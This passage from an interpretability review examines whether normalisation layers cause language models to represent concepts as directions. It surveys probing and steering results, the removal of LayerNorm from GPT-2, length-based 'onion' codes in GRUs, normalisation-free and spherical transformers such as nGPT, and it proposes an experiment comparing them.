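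Vardhan and Sai Teja propose that the length of a word's vector encodes the word's depth in the sentence structure. The correlation between length and depth was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in length. They also note that this correlation nearly disappeared after they changed the lengths, but random rescaling would weaken any correlation with length.

One of their experiments bears more directly on how changes in length do harm. They again disturbed the stream, but replaced the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 with those from an undisturbed run, so that attention and the MLPs in these layers received their normal inputs. This removed 29.9 per cent of the extra loss from changes in length and 13.7 per cent of that from rotations. The rest must come from the disturbed stream that reached later layers. For length, this would be expected if the stream and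 the updates had combined in the wrong proportions.

Probes for parts of speech gave less clear results than those of Aparin and Gaintseva. In the main comparison, the probes were 81.6 per cent accurate using direction alone, 82.3 using the full activation and 29.7 using length alone, with chance at 16.7. But in a separate analysis of seven layers, they averaged 91.6 per cent using the full activation and only 79.9 using direction alone. Length may help to identify parts of speech, or the probes may have trained less well on unit-length vectors because the numbers in them are much smaller.

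### Results in other models

Vardhan and Sai Teja repeated the loss comparison in two other model families. In OPT 1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, changing direction did 32.7 times as much damage as changing length at δ = 2. In TinyLlama 1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the result reversed, and changing length did about five times as much damage as changing direction. They suspect the type of normalisation is the cause, but TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other ways too. Both kinds of layer discard length, and Gupta and colleagues found that the two do nearly the same thing in practice. The units of δ may also matter, because if TinyLlama's activations are much shorter than Pythia's, the same δ is a much larger relative change, and for the shortest activations it would reverse the vector.

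Guda's results make it unlikely that RMSNorm in general has this effect. Guda tested ten instruction-tuned models that use RMSNorm, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. At one early layer, Guda left the activation unchanged along the predicted token's unembedding row and a few directions in which prompts differed most, and altered the rest. One intervention shuffled the coordinates of this remainder and flipped their signs at random, which keeps its length but destroys its direction. The other halved its length. Shuffling changed the output probabilities about 60 times as much as halving, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 2.85 against 0.047. When the models wrote whole answers, 6 per cent stayed identical after shuffling and 39 per cent after halving.

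Shuffling moves this part of the activation by about 1.4 times its own length, while halving moves it by only 0.5 times. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the difference in distance would account for a factor of about 8, not 60. This is only a rough guide because the changes here were large, but direction probably matters more than length in these models too.

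### From angles to axes

Experiments that could have contradicted the scale argument instead support it. Probes can detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from an activation's direction alone, even in a model whose activations differ greatly in length. Length does affect the output, but mainly by changing the directions of later activations, as one would expect in a pre-norm model.

This does not show that each concept has a fixed axis. If activations varied in length independently of their direction, a non-linear probe could read the quadrant concept (h₁h₂ > 0) equally well from raw and normalised activations, and length alone would be useless. The concept would then pass all three parts of the test without having a direction of its own. The evidence for an axis in Aparin and Gaintseva's results is the success of linear probes, which worked just as well on the raw stream. Because they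 computed a separate direction for each dataset, their results also don't show whether the two collections of film reviews share one sentiment axis.

Even a fixed axis may not be enough to predict the effect of steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) observes that similar steering directions can have very different effects on different inputs. It proposes that each concept has a central axis, but the response to steering also depends on where the activation lies around that axis, with some sectors much more sensitive than others. Two activations at the same angle to the axis could then respond quite differently to the same steering vector.

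## What happens when normalisation is removed or imposed

If normalisation causes concept directions, networks that lack it should have fewer of them. But word embeddings contain constant offsets for many relations, and the small ReLU networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* store concepts as directions, although neither has a normalisation layer. So normalisation is not necessary in general, but these systems are much simpler than transformers. Some recurrent networks without normalisation instead store information in the length of their vectors.

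### Tokens stored by length

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Networks with memory vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error.

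Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the memory vector, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence's memory vector. If the subspaces are right, the network should output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both methods failed in the smallest networks, so they tested a third idea, that a token's vector has the same direction in every position and its length indicates the position.

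| Success of the intervention, by memory size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same direction, different length | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The third arrangement is called an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off layers. Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, B is stored as the sum (1, 0.11). A has the largest coordinate, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.11). It outputs B, subtracts (0, 0.1), and outputs B again. In the networks with 64-number states, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence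 at once, but probes that removed one token at a time could.

Normalisation would make this code hard to use. After the first token, the memory is (0, 0.11) for A, B, B and (0, 0.1) for A, B. Rescaling to length 1 turns both into (0, 1), so the number of remaining Bs would be lost. The two would still differ after rescaling if the network kept a constant value in another coordinate, as Nabeshima suggests for GPT-2.

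These small GRUs fit the prediction that networks without normalisation will sometimes use length where others use direction. But the large GRUs had no normalisation either, and they gave each position its own subspace. (The onion intervention also worked on them, but Csordás and colleagues think this is because it can imitate how these networks fill their subspaces one after another.) The difference seems to come from capacity. With 30 tokens and nine positions, separate subspaces need directions for 270 combinations, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions.

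Small networks whose decoder did not receive its own outputs back as inputs used linear subspaces, presumably because they had no means of peeling. Memory size and the decoder therefore both changed the representation, even though none of the networks used normalisation. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations could also arise in transformers, but they did not test this.

### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

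One way to remove LayerNorm is to divide every activation by the same fixed number instead of by its own standard deviation. This makes the layer a linear map, so its output doubles when its input doubles, and the scale argument no longer applies.

Heimersheim (2024) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Replacing every LayerNorm layer at once damaged the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with a little training after each, worked. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The final model's loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, the gap in loss was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

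In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to every size of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered version of the Pile, the loss exceeded the best comparison model's by 0.03 for the largest size and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the others, which means perplexity was about 3 to 10 per cent higher. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

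The filter removed sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. Without it, the largest model's average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. The model was apparently far too confident about a few unusual sequences.

Baroni and colleagues then tested two interpretability methods on GPT-2 Small. Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head contributes to a token's logit by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding. With LayerNorm this is only approximate, because removing the head's output also changes the number LayerNorm divides by. The average error was 49 per cent of the true effect in the original model and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero error follows mathematically, because nothing non-linear remains between the head's output and the logits.

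The other method, attribution patching, uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors, but removing LayerNorm did not make it more accurate, so the errors probably come from other non-linear steps, in attention and the MLPs. This is some evidence that LayerNorm contributes little to the model's non-linear response to large changes in its activations.

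The entropy neurons described earlier, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, stopped working without LayerNorm, and the altered GPT-2 Medium became overconfident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 2 to 3.4 percentage points. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons explains all of the overconfidence.

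None of this tests concept directions directly, because the main experiments included no concept probes or steering vectors. Anyone who adds them will face two problems. The models learned their concepts during ordinary training with LayerNorm, and the removal took only 300 to 800 steps of fine-tuning. If concept directions survived, that would show that a model can keep them without LayerNorm, but not that it would have formed them without it. (If they disappeared, that would be strong evidence for the normalisation account.)

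The other problem is that the activations of the models without normalisation may lie closer to a sphere than those of the original models. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues penalised differences between the final activations in the spread of their coordinates, which pushes the activations towards a common length. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's activation grew to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 without it, similar to other tokens. Lengths also evened out in runs without the penalty. The altered models are therefore a better test of scale invariance than of arguments about the geometry of spheres.

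### Training without normalisation

A cleaner test would use transformers that never had normalisation layers, but until recently these were tiny. The only ones Heimersheim knew to be available to researchers were small language models, such as a four-layer one by Nabeshima. Baroni and colleagues expected training from scratch without normalisation to work only for models of about that size.

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with a function called Dynamic Tanh, which acts on every coordinate separately:

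DyT(x) = tanh(αx),

where training adjusts the number α. The function is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. The idea came from the observation that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often form a similar S-shaped curve. Transformers with Dynamic Tanh matched or exceeded their normalised counterparts, including in language modelling. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function and settled on Derf(x) = erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve with an adjustable shift s. It did better than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences.

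Neither function is scale invariant. With α = 1, Dynamic Tanh maps (0.5, 1) to (0.46, 0.76), which is 59 degrees from the horizontal axis. It maps (5, 10), which points the same way as (0.5, 1), to almost exactly (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the axis. A component in such a model can therefore respond to the length of its input vector. If the scale argument is right, these models should rely less on concept directions than ordinary transformers do.

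Models with Dynamic Tanh are an imperfect control, because Dynamic Tanh confines its outputs to a cube instead of a sphere, and a cube has special axes. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would change the behaviour of a model with Dynamic Tanh, but not of one with RMSNorm. Concepts in a Dynamic Tanh model might therefore line up with single coordinates for reasons unrelated to length. Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed divisor avoids this problem, but makes training from scratch much harder.

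Little interpretability work exists on such models. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) come closest in *SCALAR*. They trained a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare, replaced its LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh by fine-tuning, and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. They replaced LayerNorm only to simplify a derivative that one kind of autoencoder needs. They wanted to compare autoencoder designs by how many connections between features one can cut without changing the model's output. They did not test whether the replacement made concepts more or less linear, and their model, like Baroni and colleagues', was originally trained with LayerNorm.

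### Keeping everything on a sphere

One can also go the other way and add normalisation. In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, only the copies that components read are normalised. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer in which the residual stream itself has length 1 at every layer, along with the embeddings and the vectors that make up the weight matrices. If h is the stream and s is a component's output, rescaled to length 1, the update is

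h ← Norm(h + α(s − h)),

where α is a learned step size with one entry per coordinate. For example, let h = (1, 0), s = (0, 1) and α = 0.2 for both coordinates. The sum is (0.8, 0.2), which becomes (0.97, 0.24) after rescaling, so the stream turns by 14 degrees. In a pre-norm model the stream grows and later updates turn it less, but in nGPT the same step turns it equally far at any depth.

Since all the vectors have length 1, the raw logits are cosines and lie between −1 and 1. Without scaling, one token could be at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. The model therefore multiplies each token's logit by a learned scale. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the average scale in a model with 8 billion parameters grew roughly with the logarithm of training time.

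The original paper reported that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Loshchilov and Ginsburg later compared normalised and unnormalised versions of a newer architecture that mixes transformer layers with another kind, at up to 30 billion parameters. The largest normalised model reached the same loss as its unnormalised counterpart with about half as many tokens. They also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, so the spherical constraint may not account for the whole gain. Even if it does, faster training doesn't show that a model represents its concepts more linearly.

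nGPT would be a useful test because the arguments about normalisation disagree about it. The scale argument gives no reason to expect more concept directions than in a pre-norm model, whose components already ignore length. The sparse-sum version of the hypothesis suggests there may be a cost. In a pre-norm model, the strength of a concept can vary freely in the residual stream even though normalisation distorts the copies. In nGPT the stream has no such freedom, so a concept can become stronger only at the expense of the rest of the activation.

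### Emotions on a sphere

The closest work to an interpretability study of nGPT examines a single block. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (January 2026), Yamauchi and Aizawa added one transformer block to the end of several pretrained models and trained it to give similar vectors to texts that express the same emotion. They compared an ordinary pre-norm block with an nGPT block, and tested three training losses: one that separates all emotions equally, one that separates similar emotions less, and one meant to place the emotions on a circle.

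The table shows how well clusters of the resulting vectors matched the emotion labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the ordinary block's score first and the nGPT block's score second.

| Training loss | mE5 | Qwen3 Embedding 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate all emotions equally | 0.760, 0.744 | 0.756, 0.739 | 0.725, 0.577 |
| Separate similar emotions less | 0.755, 0.753 | 0.751, 0.723 | 0.710, 0.516 |
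| Place emotions on a circle | 0.717, 0.720 | 0.643, 0.659 | 0.579, 0.382 |

The two kinds of block scored about the same on mE5 and Qwen, but the nGPT block did much worse on Llama. Yamauchi and Aizawa suggest that text-generating models like Llama rely more on vector length. That is hard to reconcile with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that probes on Llama models did almost as well without it. The nGPT block may have been harder to train on Llama.

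They then plotted the vectors inside both blocks of the Qwen model in two dimensions. With the ordinary block, each emotion formed a long, straight cluster, which they describe as a concept appearing as a direction. With the nGPT block, the clusters had complicated curved shapes. They conclude that on a sphere, where only angles can differ, a direction represents a mixture of concepts instead of one.

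This looks like evidence that stronger normalisation makes concepts less linear, the opposite of what the normalisation account suggests. But the evidence is weak, because it consists of plots of one model, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can bend shapes. The straightness may also be a side effect of the training loss. The loss compares vectors only by angle, apparently for both blocks, so the ordinary block's outputs can vary in length without affecting it. Vectors that share a direction but differ in length form a straight line from the origin, and on a sphere that line shrinks to a point. nGPT therefore cannot produce a cluster of this kind, however linear its concepts are. A linear probe for each emotion, trained on both blocks, would have been more informative. The ordinary block also contains RMSNorm, so the comparison is between two amounts of normalisation and does not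 show what happens without it.

The comparison of losses is more useful. Yamauchi and Aizawa measured how closely the distances between emotions matched a circular arrangement from psychology. For nGPT blocks on mE5, the correlation was 0.22 with the loss that separates all emotions equally and 0.76 with the circular loss. For ordinary blocks it was 0.32 and 0.76. The sphere was the same in both nGPT cases, so it was the loss that decided whether the emotions formed a circle. (On Qwen, the kind of block mattered too. With the first loss, the correlation was 0.31 for the ordinary block and 0.55 for nGPT.)

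In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to compress colours into vectors of four or five numbers, normalised to length 1, and then reconstruct them. They note that, without further guidance, representations crowd into small regions of the sphere and are hard to separate. They added one term to the loss that spreads the vectors out and another that pulls examples labelled "red" towards a chosen direction. Labels on about 0.09 per cent of the examples were enough for the second term to give the network a direction for red. In the network they examined, projecting out that direction spoiled the reconstruction of red and left lime, cyan and purple intact.

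### A decisive experiment

The most direct test would be to train transformers from scratch with and without normalisation, then run the same probes and steering tests on all of them. One group would use RMSNorm, another Dynamic Tanh or a fixed divisor, and a third nGPT. All the models would have the same size, number of layers and training data, and each group would include several random seeds. A fixed divisor removes normalisation more cleanly than Dynamic Tanh, so it would be worth including at whatever size it can be trained.

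Lee and colleagues' definition, which tests separately whether a representation forms and whether it is used, is a good template. The experimenters should fix the list of concepts in advance and include some that are usually represented linearly, such as sentiment and a country's capital, and some that are not, such as a company's chief executive and the days of the week.

Several details could spoil the comparison:

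- The models should be compared at equal loss as well as after equal training, because nGPT learns faster and a worse model may just know less.
- A linear probe's accuracy should be compared with a non-linear probe's on the same activations. If both fall, the model has lost information about the concept. If only the linear probe's accuracy falls, the model still has the information but in a less linear form.
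- Steering needs a range of strengths, measured relative to the typical length of an activation, because its effect levels off at high strengths in a normalised model but need not without normalisation.

The accounts make different predictions about the results:

| Account | Without normalisation | With nGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Components ignore length | The gap between linear and non-linear probes widens, and some concepts move into length | About the same as pre-norm |
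| Training data and linear readouts | Little change | Little change |
| Normalisation turns length into direction | Truth becomes less linear, unless an MLP makes up for it | Truth stays linear |
| Normalisation disturbs sums | Concept strengths become easier to read separately | Concept strengths interfere more |

The frequency threshold that Merullo and colleagues found for linear factual relations would give a finer measure. The threshold should be higher in a model without normalisation if normalisation favours linearity but isn't essential to it, and unchanged if only the data matter.

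No comparison of this kind seems to have been published, though a small one may exist. The truth experiment is the best place to start because the theory makes its sharpest prediction there. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that normalisation creates the truth direction in their simplified model by comparing the same weights with and without it. But a network trained without normalisation would learn different weights, and if it had MLPs, it might find another way to represent truth linearly. Their small attention-only models each took at most half an hour to train on graphics cards that were already several generations old.
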